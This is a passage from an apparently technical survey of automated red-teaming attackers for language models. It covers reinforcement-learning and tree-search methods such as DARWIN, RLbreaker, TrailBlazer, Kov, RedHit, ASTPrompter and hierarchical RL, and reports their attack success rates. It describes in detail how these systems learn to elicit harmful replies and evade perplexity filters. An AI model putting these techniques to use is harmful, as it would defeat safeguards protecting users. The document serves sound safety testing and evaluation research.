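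One-step updates also pool evidence, which is a more useful advantage here. Suppose ten first strategies each lead to B four times, and C then succeeds 40% of the time. With full returns, the attacker judges each first strategy on four outcomes, with a standard error of about 0.24 before discounting. With one-step updates, the attacker estimates the value of what follows B from all 40 outcomes, with a standard error of about 0.08, and can use that estimate for all ten first strategies.

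An attacker can also choose a point between the two methods. The standard way to do this is TD(λ), described in *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh, Young and colleagues, 2024), whose setting λ runs from 0 for one-step updates to 1 for full returns. With λ at 0.5, the first success in the example gives values of 0.101, 0.225 and 0.5, which happen to match the result of updating backwards.

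### How much DARWIN's table contributes

When Qi and colleagues removed what they call Markov selection, DARWIN's ASR on GPT-5.5 fell from 93.7% to 84.5%, and the average number of queries per request rose from 18.4 to 39.0. This test removed the whole mechanism at once. They did not test setting γ to 0, which would have left a table that learns from observed outcomes alone, so it is unclear whether passing value back contributed to these differences.

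The table seems to have contributed little. At 18.4 queries per request, the 400 requests in HarmBench take about 7,400 queries. The table doesn't govern the first query of each chain, so at most two-thirds of the queries, about 4,900, update one of its 40,000 entries. The result on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is even harder to explain. Removing the selection raised the average there from 2.4 queries to 13.2, but an average of 2.4 means that many requests must succeed at the first or second query, and the table doesn't affect the first. Some of the saving probably comes from a good choice of first strategy, which the removed component may also have covered.

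An earlier system by some of the same researchers gives a clearer picture. Qi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *MAJIC*, used the same update rule with five kinds of strategy, but they did not start from a uniform table. They practised on a small open model with 50 harmful requests and measured how often strategy j succeeded after strategy i had failed. These starting values record immediate outcomes only, with no later values in them. On GPT-4o the versions compared as follows:

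| Choice of next strategy | ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.2% | 33.4 |
| Uniform starting table, with updates | 70.3% | 26.5 |
| Measured starting table, no updates | 76.5% | 20.2 |
| Measured starting table, with updates | 95.7% | 13.1 |

Learning from scratch added about 5 percentage points to random choice. The measured table added 11 without any learning on the target, and the two together added 30. The update rule seems to need decent starting values to help much, and DARWIN doesn't provide any. This may be because repeating MAJIC's practice runs for 200 strategies could take 2 million attempts.

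### Neural networks in place of the table

A table learns about each pair separately, whereas a neural network, like the one in Zymet and colleagues' bandit, can apply experience to similar situations. RLbreaker, a 2024 attack program, chooses its actions with such a network. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of RLbreaker's design matter.

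The attacker here starts from a template, a text with a gap for the harmful request. At each step it picks one of five operations, such as shortening or rephrasing, and a helper language model carries it out. The program then fills the gap in the new template with harmful requests, sends the resulting prompts to the target, and compares the replies with reference answers from a model that had no safety training.

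The state consists of an embedding, the step number, a flag for the end of the episode and the previous operation. The embedding represents the current template in the body of the paper, but the target's latest reply in the appendix. These states are very different because an attacker with only the template has no direct information about how the target responded. The paper's two definitions of the rewards also differ slightly, but roughly, the dense reward is the similarity between reply and reference at every step, and the sparse reward is 1 when the similarity exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

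Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained the attacker with two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice in this field, adjusts the policy directly, in small steps, towards actions that turned out better than expected. Double DQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Double DQN uses one network to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value.

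PPO and Double DQN performed about equally well on all four targets. PPO, with λ set to 0.95, blends returns over many steps, while Double DQN passes value back one step at a time, which could make it learn more slowly. Double DQN probably makes up for this without extra queries by storing up to 100,000 past steps and training on them repeatedly.

The choice of reward made more difference. The table gives the ASR for PPO and, as a baseline, for the same requests without rewriting.

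| Target | Baseline | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that dense rewards and long episodes are the main drivers of success, but their results only partly support this. On the two Llama models, the 95% intervals for dense and sparse rewards overlap, and on the other two models the sparse reward was clearly better. A dense reward credits the attacker at every step for staying fairly close to the reference answer, even if it never crosses the threshold. The case for dense rewards is stronger when a separate safety filter checks the messages and replies, because they then did better with every combination of filter and target. With a filter in place, the sparse reward is nearly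 always 0, so either algorithm usually has no reward to pass back to earlier steps.

Longer episodes, up to 50 steps, helped on the Llama models. On Qwen3-4B the shortest episodes, 5 steps, worked best, and on Tiny-aya-global the length hardly mattered. Doubling the number of operations to ten made the attacker worse with the same amount of training, presumably because it had to spread its tries over more options. Training on 20 requests worked better than training on 5 or on all 520. A bonus for reaching the similarity threshold had no measurable benefit.

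All these figures depend on a crude judge, which counts a reply as a success if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.7 and it contains no listed refusal words. The one success the paper prints at length has a similarity of 0.93, but the reply is mostly advice on handling firearms safely. The ASR therefore probably overstates how much harmful material the attacker obtained. The targets were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

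### What a record of the last strategy leaves out

DARWIN's message contains every layer applied so far, but its table records only the most recent one. The shop-assistant tester who recorded only the turn number made the same mistake, and Q-learning carries the resulting error into the values of earlier choices. If C always succeeds after A and then B, but never after D and then B, an attacker that uses both openings equally often will value B at about 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5) after either, when the true values are 0.9 and 0. Pooling different histories made the one-step estimates less noisy, but here it makes the estimates wrong.

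The table also doesn't account for the request, the target's reply or the position in the chain. Enlarging it is impractical because including one more strategy in each entry would increase DARWIN's 40,000 entries to 8 million. Researchers who want to include more of the chain therefore use neural networks.

Yoon, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TrailBlazer*, kept RLbreaker's five operations and its reward and changed only the state. RLbreaker's state is an embedding of the current prompt. TrailBlazer adds a record of the last K steps, each with the earlier prompt, the operation, the reward and four features of the target's reply, such as whether it was a refusal. An attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each of these steps. Yoon and colleagues trained the attacker on 364 harmful requests and tested it on 156 others, with up to 50 queries for each. On Llama-3.2-11B they varied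 K:

| Steps of history | ASR | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| None (RLbreaker) | 37.2% | 21.4 |
| 1 | 65.4% | 17.9 |
| 2 | 85.3% | 17.3 |
| 3 | 83.3% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 89.7% | 17.9 |
| 5 | 95.5% | 6.3 |

The 28-point gain from adding one step of history is weak evidence that memory helps. RLbreaker's state contains nothing about the target's replies, so that step also gives the attacker its first view of them. The further 30-point gain from one step to five is better evidence because only older steps were added. The small differences between two, three and four steps could easily be chance with 156 requests.

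Even so, more history did not automatically help. When Yoon and colleagues used five steps of history without the attention mechanism, the ASR on the same target was 60.3%, lower than with a single step and attention. On gpt-oss-20b, history without attention raised the ASR from 4.5% to 74.8%, and attention added another 10 points. Yoon and colleagues think that attackers without memory get stuck in repeated refusals on this model.

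Using history helped little where the memoryless attacker already did well. On Gemma-3-12B, RLbreaker succeeded on 98.7% of requests with 1.6 queries per success, while TrailBlazer reached 100% but needed 3.5. Some of what the attacker learned from history was also specific to the target. After training on Llama-3.2-11B, TrailBlazer scored 94.9% on Qwen3-14B but only 1.3% on gpt-oss-20b, the same as RLbreaker.

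## Tree search for failures, from aircraft to language models

A table of strategy pairs pools all the histories that end with the same strategy. Tree search keeps a separate estimate for every sequence of actions it has tried, so B after A and B after D have their own entries, but each estimate rests on fewer tries. Engineers used tree search to look for failures in aircraft software years before researchers applied it to language models. The original version looked for the most likely failure, but several later versions dropped that aim.

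### The most likely path to a failure

ACAS X is software that tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their course when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration created it to replace an older system called TCAS. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X with adaptive stress testing, a method they first published in 2015.

In many simulations it is easy to produce a failure that teaches nothing. An oncoming car can always swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment, and no driving software could avoid the crash. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure:

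maximise p(x₀|s₀) × p(x₁|s₁) × p(x₂|s₂) × …, provided that the last state is a failure

Here s is the state of the simulation and x is a disturbance, meaning anything random in the target's surroundings. In the ACAS X tests, the disturbances were the pilots' choices of speed, climb and turn. The attacker is a search program that picks a disturbance at every step.

To make this an MDP, Lee and colleagues use a reward with three parts:

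| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | A fixed bonus of zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |
| At every earlier step | log p(x\|s), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability |

The miss distance is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. It distinguishes near misses from wide ones even before the search has found a failure. DARWIN's all-or-nothing reward has no comparable term.

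The logarithms make the search prefer likely failures. Rewards add up over a run, while probabilities multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Take two paths that both end in a failure after three disturbances:

| Probabilities of the disturbances | Product | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.025 | −3.69 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.008 | −4.83 |

The path with the larger product also has the higher sum, even though it contains the least likely single step. The sum reliably ranks paths by probability only when the discount factor γ is 1. If γ were 0.4 and the step with probability 0.1 came first, the more probable path would have a discounted sum of −2.69 and the other −2.51, so the search would choose the less probable path.

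The bonus and the miss distance have to outweigh the logarithms, or the search would favor likely paths on which nothing goes wrong. One failure that Lee and colleagues found had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, whose logarithm is about −40. They count a failure when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so any miss leaves more than 100 feet between them. If the program measures distance in feet, even the narrowest miss loses more than 100 points, so this failure would normally still score higher than a miss.

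*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the probability of the most likely failure path is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure path. It adds that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and that the search can get stuck on a path that is only locally optimal, in which case the limit is wrong. The limit applies only to individual paths, so a thousand less likely failure paths can together be a greater risk than the most likely one.

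### Monte Carlo tree search step by step

Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The root of the tree is the start of the simulation, each branch is an action, and each node stands for the sequence of actions that leads to it. The program repeats four steps until it runs out of budget.

**Selection.** Starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the highest UCT score (from "upper confidence tree") until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built:

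UCT score = Q(s,a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

Q(s,a) is the average return of runs that took action a from node s, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s,a) is the number of those visits that took action a. This formula applies UCB1 separately at every node, and its bonus matches UCB1's when c is √2. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026), which uses MCTS for an unrelated problem, sets c to √2. Lee and colleagues set c to 100, presumably because their returns include distances and logarithms and so span a much wider range than 0 to 1.

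Suppose a node has had 12 visits, c is √2, and the only reward is a 1 for a failure:

| | Average return | Visits | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 0.30 | 8 | 1.09 |
| Branch B | 0.20 | 4 | 1.31 |

The program follows B, which has the lower average but also the thinner evidence.

In the **expansion** step, the program adds a new node to the tree. The usual rule gives every untried action an infinite score, so the program tries each one once before repeating any. That fails when there are more possible actions than visits, because the program would never take the same branch twice and every average would rest on a single run. Lee and colleagues use progressive widening, which allows a new branch only while the number of branches at the node is below k N(s)^α, where N(s) is the number of visits to the node, k is 0.5 and α is 0.85. A node can then have 4 branches after 10 visits,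 26 after 100 and about 320 after 2,000. In a search of 2,000 runs, the branches at the root average about six visits each.

In the **rollout** step, the program starts from the new node and draws the remaining disturbances at random, according to their natural probabilities, until the simulation ends. The result is a first, noisy estimate of the node's value.

**Backup.** The program revises the average of every branch it took on the way down:

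Q ← Q + (G − Q) / N

G is the return from that branch onward, and N is the number of visits to the branch, including this one. If the run through branch B ends in a failure, G is 1, and B's average rises from 0.20 over four visits to 0.20 + 0.80/5 = 0.36 over five. A branch closer to the root that had averaged 0.10 over 19 visits would rise only to 0.145, because each new run changes the average less as visits accumulate.

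Unlike DARWIN's one-step updates, each backup uses the full return, so one success immediately raises the estimated value of the first action in the sequence.

When the search ends, MCTS normally outputs the best first action. Lee and colleagues instead keep the run with the highest return. This suits a tester, who wants an example of a failure to study and doesn't need a good average. The best run often comes from a rollout, whose random steps the tree doesn't store, so the program has to record that run separately.

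### Replaying random seeds to reach a hidden state

Lee and colleagues received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal memory they could not read or set. The search therefore could not save the state at a node and return to it later, which MCTS needs to do many times.

They solved this by controlling the simulator's randomness. A computer's "random" numbers come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. The attacker therefore acts by choosing a seed. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance, moves forward one step, and returns the disturbance's probability, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. To return to a node, the program restarts the simulation and replays the seeds that led there, so it can use the list of seeds in place of the hidden state.

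A tester can return a chat model to an earlier point in a conversation by resending the transcript up to that point. But the model's next reply will still be random unless the tester also controls how the model samples its words. A conversation that produced a failure once may therefore produce a refusal the next time, whereas replaying the seeds in the ACAS X simulator reproduces a failure exactly.

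### The near-collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 runs for each encounter, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft, using 1,000 runs for each. The encounters began in positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision, and the search then chose the pilots' actions to bring one about, so these rates do not estimate the risk of flying. Where the search found no near-collision, it is unclear whether none was possible or the search missed it.

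The examples were more useful than the rates. In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond to the first instruction, so an aircraft told to climb started from below the other. In some three-aircraft cases, the systems coordinated in pairs and sent each aircraft conflicting messages, and none of the three moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

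Other failures required one aircraft to accelerate suddenly towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think such cases are even less likely than they calculated, because real pilots receive an early warning about nearby traffic, which the simulation left out. The pilot model was based on a large body of radar data, but its likelihoods were still inaccurate where the simulation omitted something that changes how pilots behave.

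Lee and colleagues developed differential stress testing to compare the two systems directly. It runs two simulators in parallel from the same seeds, one with the system under test and one with a baseline. The search receives the usual bonus when the tested system fails and an equal penalty when the baseline fails. The two miss distances also enter the reward with opposite signs, so the reward is highest when the tested system fails while the baseline keeps its aircraft well apart.

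| Tested system | Baseline | Encounters searched | Near-collisions found | Different encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 2,700 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 2,700 | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the search found 39% more near-collisions for TCAS. The last column is probably the better comparison, because the search returned the ten best runs for each encounter, and runs from the same starting position may be nearly identical. By that count, TCAS had failures of its own in more than twice as many encounters as ACAS X did. Ordinary large-scale simulations also favoured ACAS X, which had a 17% to 54% lower probability of a near-collision. Developers of language models face the same question whenever they replace an old version with a new one, and a differential search would look for failures that the old version didn't have.

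Lee and colleagues also compared MCTS with plain Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the simulation repeatedly with random disturbances. Both methods had the same computing time on a laptop and searched the same kind of two-aircraft encounter. MCTS found more near-collisions as the time increased, while plain sampling found none. Rollouts draw disturbances the same way plain sampling does, so the difference comes from the tree, which directs more runs to opening sequences of disturbances that brought the aircraft close together in earlier runs. The comparison does not show that MCTS is better than other optimisation methods, which would also have used the miss distance.

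### Kov and the first changes for language models

*Kov* (Moss, 2024) used MCTS to search for a suffix, a short string of tokens that the attacker adds to a harmful request to make the target comply. An existing method improves such suffixes with gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the model's output. Computing gradients requires access to a model's internals, which developers of closed models don't provide. *Kov* therefore ran one search on an open surrogate model, Vicuna-7B, and used the results in a second search on the closed target, GPT-3.5.

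| | Search on the surrogate | Search on the target |
|---|---|---|
| State | The request with its current suffix | The same text and the target's reply |
| Action | A new suffix from one step of the gradient method | A new suffix from the search on the surrogate |
| Transition | The new suffix replaces the old one | The new suffix replaces the old one, and the target replies |
| Reward | Higher when the surrogate is more likely to comply and the text is more natural | The average score from OpenAI's moderation tool, between 0 and 1 |

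The surrogate also replaces the rollout. When the program adds a node to the second tree, it uses the surrogate to estimate the node's future value, without querying the target again. The whole search used only 10 queries to GPT-3.5. A search of one aircraft encounter used 2,000 simulated runs, which was practical because each run took very little time on an ordinary computer.

Moss tested five harmful requests. GPT-3.5 complied with three without any suffix, four after the gradient method alone, and all five after Kov, a gain of one request over the simpler method. No method succeeded on GPT-4. Moss suggests that newer models may be more robust to these attacks, though the failure could also reflect moderation built into GPT-4. The models tested were versions from late 2023 and early 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

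The problem had also become less sequential than in the aircraft tests. An early disturbance moves an aircraft, and everything later starts from its new position. In Kov, each suffix replaces the last, and the target receives only the newest text. Earlier actions affect only the attacker's search, because the gradient method starts each improvement from the current suffix. A high value at a node means that the text there is a good starting point for further changes.

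### Trees of prompts and trees of conversations

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra and colleagues published in 2023, searches a tree of prompts without MCTS. An attacker model writes several variations of a prompt, and the program keeps only the best-scoring ones and repeats from those. TAP has no backup step, so later variations never change the score of the prompt they came from.

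Pruning saves queries because the program never returns to a weak branch. It works well when a prompt's own score is a good guide to how its variations will score, but in the earlier shop assistant example it is a poor guide. A program that pruned openings by their immediate scores would tend to keep the direct question and discard the patient opening, which scores nothing itself. MCTS could keep both, and a successful run through the patient opening would raise that opening's value.

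*RedHit* (Sorkhpour, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) uses UCT to search a tree of prompts. Each node holds a prompt, the target's response and a reward, and its children are rewritten versions of the prompt. The reward is the share of the target's replies that a set of detectors flags as a successful attack. The target answers each prompt five or six times, so each node's reward averages over some of the target's randomness. This takes more queries per node but reduces the effect of a single lucky reply.

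RedHit runs 100 rounds with five searches of the tree in each. After every round, Sorkhpour and colleagues train the attacker to prefer the prompts that scored well over those that scored badly. The tree therefore has two uses, as it directs the search and also supplies training data. They removed the main components one at a time and measured the ASR on two targets:

| Version | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
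|---|---|---|
| Full RedHit | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| Without written reasoning by the attacker | 78.4% | 74.6% |
| Without training on preferences | 75.1% | 71.5% |
| Without tree search | 73.9% | 69.2% |
| Without any of the three | 68.2% | 64.0% |

Tree search made the largest difference on both targets, but its margin over the other components is small. If each figure is based on 100 prompts, as in the main comparison, the standard error is about four points, so the ranking of the three components could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from passing values back up the tree. The text describes a backup after each simulation, but the published algorithm only selects a node, writes new prompts, scores them and adds them to the tree. Against Gemma 3, the full system scored 75.2%, below the 87.4% scored by Garak, a standard testing tool with automatically generated attacks.

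*LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the aircraft work, because its tree contains whole conversations and each message changes what the target sees next. Its search collects unsafe conversations for training a safety classifier, and the targets accept images as well as text. A node is the conversation so far, and each expansion consists of a message from the attacker, a reply from the target and a score from the judge. The score, from 1 to 5, covers all the target's replies up to that point. A rollout continues the conversation for a few more turns, and its reward is the final score rescaled to between 0 and 1.

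To choose between the children of a node v, the program uses a relative of UCT called PUCT. For each child u it computes

(1 − β) × average return + β × best score below u + a × P(u) × √N(v) / (1 + N(u))

The setting β, between 0 and 1, controls how much the best result counts compared with the average. With β at 0.5, a branch with an average of 0.2 and a best result of 1.0 gets 0.6 from the first two terms, while a branch with an average of 0.4 and a best result of 0.5 gets 0.45. Counting the best result favours branches that have produced at least one serious failure, which makes sense when the aim is to collect examples.

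The last term is the exploration bonus, and a sets its size. Unlike UCT's bonus, it is multiplied by P(u), the judge's rescaled score for the conversation at u. If Huang and colleagues rescale this score the same way as the reward, a conversation that has drawn only harmless replies has a P(u) of 0 and gets no exploration bonus, however few visits it has had. An opening that needs more turns to work can still gain value from its rollout. But if that first rollout happens to go badly, the program has little reason to return, whereas UCT would eventually try the opening again.

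Huang and colleagues report attack success rates of 51.7% on GPT-5-mini, 73.8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 90.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 98.2% on GPT-4o, using the same search settings for each target. They count a success when the search finds at least one unsafe conversation for a test goal. They describe the test as 60 goals, but the figures for GPT-4o and Claude cannot come from 60 goals. The GPT-4o figure fits 55 out of 56, and the Claude figure fits 45 out of 61. GPT-4o also judged all the conversations, including its own.

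Huang and colleagues analyzed how the images and the number of turns contributed to the results, but they did not compare the tree with a single line of conversation, so the high rates are weak evidence for MCTS itself. The judge's average mark rose over the first six turns, which fits the idea that earlier messages prepare the target for later ones. But this average includes only conversations selected for being unsafe, and any conversation that begins with harmless questions and ends in a failure has to show a rise somewhere.

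### Failures that no user would meet

The rewards in *LLaVAShield* and *RedHit* do not depend on how likely anyone is to send the attacker's messages. Without the logarithm term, the search treats a failure after an ordinary question the same as a failure after a text no user would write. It may well return the second kind, because strange texts far outnumber ordinary ones.

How much it matters that a message is common in ordinary use depends on the danger the test is meant to find. An attacker will send whatever works, so the message's frequency is almost irrelevant. Frequency is essential when the concern is harm in everyday use, such as a chatbot that encourages a distressed person. A developer with a thousand known failures and time to fix ten would want to know which ones users are likely to encounter.

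Natural text has an advantage even in tests for deliberate attacks. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) notes that simple filters can easily stop unnatural prompts. These filters measure perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would seem to be choosing from at each position. Perplexity is low for predictable text and very high for random text.

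Moss included perplexity in the surrogate's reward to make the attack text more natural and easier to interpret. The suffixes had an average log-perplexity of 12.9, compared with 14.3 for the gradient method without the term. That is still a perplexity of about 400,000, so the suffixes were close to gibberish.

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, made a more direct attempt to bring the likelihood term back. They present red-teaming as a case of adaptive stress testing, and Mykel Kochenderfer worked on both *ASTPrompter* and the ACAS X study. The attacker joins a harmless conversation from the forum Reddit and tries to make the target produce unsafe text. Its reward for each message is

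R = α U(reply) + ζ U(message and reply) + w × log p(message | conversation) / length

U is the probability that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 assigns to "unsafe", and α and ζ are weights. In the last term, p is the probability that the target would have continued the conversation with the attacker's message, and w controls how much this counts.

This differs from the aircraft reward in two ways. First, Lee and colleagues put failure ahead of likelihood, while Hardy and colleagues add the two together. With w at 0.25, lowering the log-perplexity by 4 adds as much reward as raising one of the scaled unsafety scores from 0 to 1, so a fluent harmless message can score higher than an awkward one that succeeds. Second, dividing by the length gives an average per token, which no longer ranks texts by their total probability. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each score the same as twenty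 such tokens, although the longer text is about a thousand times less likely. The average measures how natural the wording is, and without it the attacker could improve its score by writing less.

Hardy and colleagues don't use UCT. During training, the attacker writes two messages at each point in the conversation, the target replies to both, and the process repeats from each reply, which produces a small tree. The program compares the two rewards in each pair and trains the attacker to prefer the better message. They then tested the attacker in three-turn conversations with Llama-3.1 8B:

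| Source of the attacker's messages | Average log-perplexity | Replies judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter, w = 0.25 | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Model trained on a set of toxic prompts | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier attack program | 4.42 | 5.7% |
| Prompts written by people | 4.28 | 3.0% |
| Model without any training for attack | 3.07 | 2.6% |

Hardy and colleagues summarise this as a success rate about five times higher with messages 2.1 times as likely, but the two figures appear to come from comparisons with different rivals. The factor of five is relative to the model trained on toxic prompts, whose messages were slightly more natural than ASTPrompter's. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter, which had a lower success rate. The result is still impressive, since ASTPrompter raised the share of unsafe replies from 2.6% to 39.0% with only a modest increase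 in perplexity over the untrained model. However, it comes from a single training run, and the researchers used the same classifier to train the attacker and to score the final test.

When they varied w, a larger weight on likelihood gave more natural messages but fewer successes. Within each method's output, however, the more natural messages succeeded more often. These findings are compatible. An attacker rewarded only for unsafe replies drifts towards strange text because its reward does not penalise strangeness, even though such text is not especially effective.

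Hardy and colleagues also tested each trained attacker on four targets. The attacker based on Mistral 7B had average unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76, the one based on Llama-3.1 8B between 0.20 and 0.24, and the one based on TinyLlama between 0.06 and 0.07. The scores thus depended almost entirely on the attacker, probably because the targets were base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. Such a model tends to continue in the tone of the preceding text, so the test may have measured how provocative each attacker's writing was more than any weakness of a particular target.

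Using base models also allowed Hardy and colleagues to use the target's own probabilities. A base model continues a forum discussion by writing what the next participant might say, so its probability for a message is a reasonable estimate of how often people write such things. A chat model learns mainly to write the assistant's side of a conversation, so its probability for a user's message is a poorer guide. Perplexity also measures wording more than intent, so a fluent request for help with a crime can have low perplexity even if very few people would send it. A separate model of what users send, trained on real conversations as the pilot model was trained on radar data, would match the aircraft tests more closely.

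## Learning how to steer a whole conversation

Tree search starts from scratch for each test goal, and the values in its tree are of little use for the next one. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, by Ruohao Guo and colleagues, introduces DialTree, an attacker that learns how to conduct a conversation by training on other goals. In the paper's comparison, DialTree sent the target an average of 2.8 queries per goal, while TAP and PAIR, which search for a working prompt one goal at a time, sent about 40. Part of the gap comes from DialTree's limit of five messages per conversation, but DialTree also succeeded far more often.

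Training uses queries as well. DialTree's settings allow up to 116 exchanges in each training tree, and ten passes over 500 goals make 5,000 trees, so the total could reach 580,000 queries. If training saves about 37 queries per test goal, a tester would need nearly 16,000 goals to save as many queries as training used. Training still makes sense because its queries go to a small open model on the tester's own machines, while test queries often go to a commercial model whose provider charges for each one and may block a client that keeps sending harmful requests.

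RLbreaker and TrailBlazer apply one trained policy to many requests, but they only choose among five ways of rewriting a prompt. Two systems from 2025 write every message of a conversation themselves and differ in how they credit an early message for a later success.

### A value for each turn and each token

*Automatic LLM Red Teaming* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025; later retitled *There are Levels to It*) uses hierarchical reinforcement learning to divide the attacker into two policies. The high-level policy receives the test goal and the conversation so far, and picks a guide, a short instruction about the manner of the next message. The main version has ten prewritten guides. The low-level policy receives the conversation and the guide but not the goal, and writes the message one token at a time.

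The split puts fewer steps between a choice and its reward. Thirty messages of 100 tokens each require 3,000 token choices. If γ is 0.99 per token, a reward at the end is discounted to about 10⁻¹³ of its value at the first token. Belaire and colleagues instead apply a γ of 0.99 per turn, so a reward on the thirtieth turn keeps about 0.75 of its value on the first.

The high-level value function estimates the worth of choosing guide g in state s:

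Q₁(s,g) = E[ U(reply) − U(message) + γ V₁(s′) ]

U is the probability of "unsafe" given by the judge, Llama Guard, and s′ is the conversation after the reply. Subtracting the message's own score favours harmless-looking messages that draw harmful replies. The last term rewards preparation, as in the shop-assistant example. The program learns Q₁ through one-step backups, but it learns faster than in the earlier three-step chain because the judge scores every turn.

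This objective doesn't quite match the test. A test conversation succeeds if any reply is harmful, whereas Q₁ adds up the scores of all turns. Unless training conversations stop at the first harmful reply, ten replies that score 0.3 can add up to more than one reply that scores 1.

The low-level value function, V₂, covers only the current message. It estimates the discounted rewards of the tokens still to come, so it needs a reward for each token. The judge scores only whole texts, so Belaire and colleagues hide a token from the finished message and score the exchange again. The token's reward is the amount by which the score falls. The score is U(reply) − U(message) plus a term for how closely the message follows its guide.

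Hiding one token at a time can miss important tokens. Suppose an exchange scores 0.8 if the message contains either of two words and 0.2 if it contains neither. Hiding one word doesn't change the score, so both words would get a reward of 0. The program therefore also hides pairs, and rewards each token with the average drop in score over every test that hides it. To save computing, it does this only for the five tokens that receive the most attention in the judge. Each of these is hidden in five tests, once alone and four times in pairs. If the two words are among the five, only the test that hides both lowers the score, by 0.6, so each word gets 0.6/5 = 0.12. This method takes 15 extra readings by the judge per message and no extra queries to the target.

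The drawback of this shortcut is that the target never answers the altered message. The judge only scores the original reply again, alongside a message with a token missing. The reward therefore measures how much a token affects the judge's score, not whether it changed what the target wrote. A word that persuaded the target but doesn't change the judge's score gets no reward. Even so, this method gave better results in training than sharing the reward equally among the tokens or giving later tokens more of it.

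### The token-level MDP of 2023

The first version of the paper claimed to be the first to formulate multi-turn red-teaming as an MDP. Two years earlier, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had used an MDP in a system for conversations of several rounds, but each of its episodes covers a single sentence. The state is the sentence so far, the action is the next token, and the value function estimates the reward still to come before the sentence ends.

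Ma and colleagues model the conversation as a game in which both the attacker and the target learn. Each player's payoff is the sum over all rounds, so in principle an early message gets credit for its effect on later rounds. But in their experiments, they trained the attacker with PPO, using the toxicity and diversity of the current round as the reward. A message that sets up a success two rounds later therefore seems to get no credit for it.

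Belaire and colleagues add a value function that treats each turn as a step, so their claim to be first holds only for an MDP defined this way. Two-level training for language models also existed already. They cite ArCHer, a 2024 method that uses it to train language-model agents for other multi-turn tasks.

### Results of the hierarchical attacker

Belaire and colleagues trained the attacker against Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on several models, with up to 30 turns per conversation. Its rivals included MTSA, which trains an attacker on preferences between conversations, X-Teaming, in which several language models plan the attack together, and Ferret, which varies prompts and uses a scoring model to select the best. The ASR on HarmBench was as follows:

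| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, prewritten guides | 97.0% | 89.1% | 43.5% |
| Hierarchical, guides revised by a language model | 97.0% | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| Hierarchical, blank guides | 35.0% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| MTSA | 87.0% | 35.0% | 31.5% |
| X-Teaming | 86.1% | 12.1% | 17.5% |
| Ferret | 82.5% | 81.7% | 18.7% |

The blank guides are meant to show what the attacker can do without a high-level policy. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the hierarchy, because the low-level policy had learned to write with guides and then had to work without them. It also combines any benefit from having ten different guides with any benefit from choosing between them well. Picking guides at random would separate the two. The high-level policy often opened with one particular guide and then spread its choices more widely, which is some evidence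 that it learned to choose.

Belaire and colleagues also tested targets that receive only the latest message, which makes a thirty-turn conversation thirty separate tries, apart from what the attacker remembers. PAIR succeeded on 93.0% of goals against this kind of target and 52.5% against one that received the whole conversation, so a visible history of failed attempts seems to hurt an attacker that doesn't plan for it. The hierarchical attacker also did better when the target lacked the history, but the gap was much smaller, at 99.9% versus 97.0%. With only five turns, the gap grew to 75.2% versus 62.5%. Its high ASR is therefore weak evidence that it had learned to build up to a failure over several turns. It may mostly have learned to write good single messages that still work after an earlier refusal.

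### DialTree and its training tree

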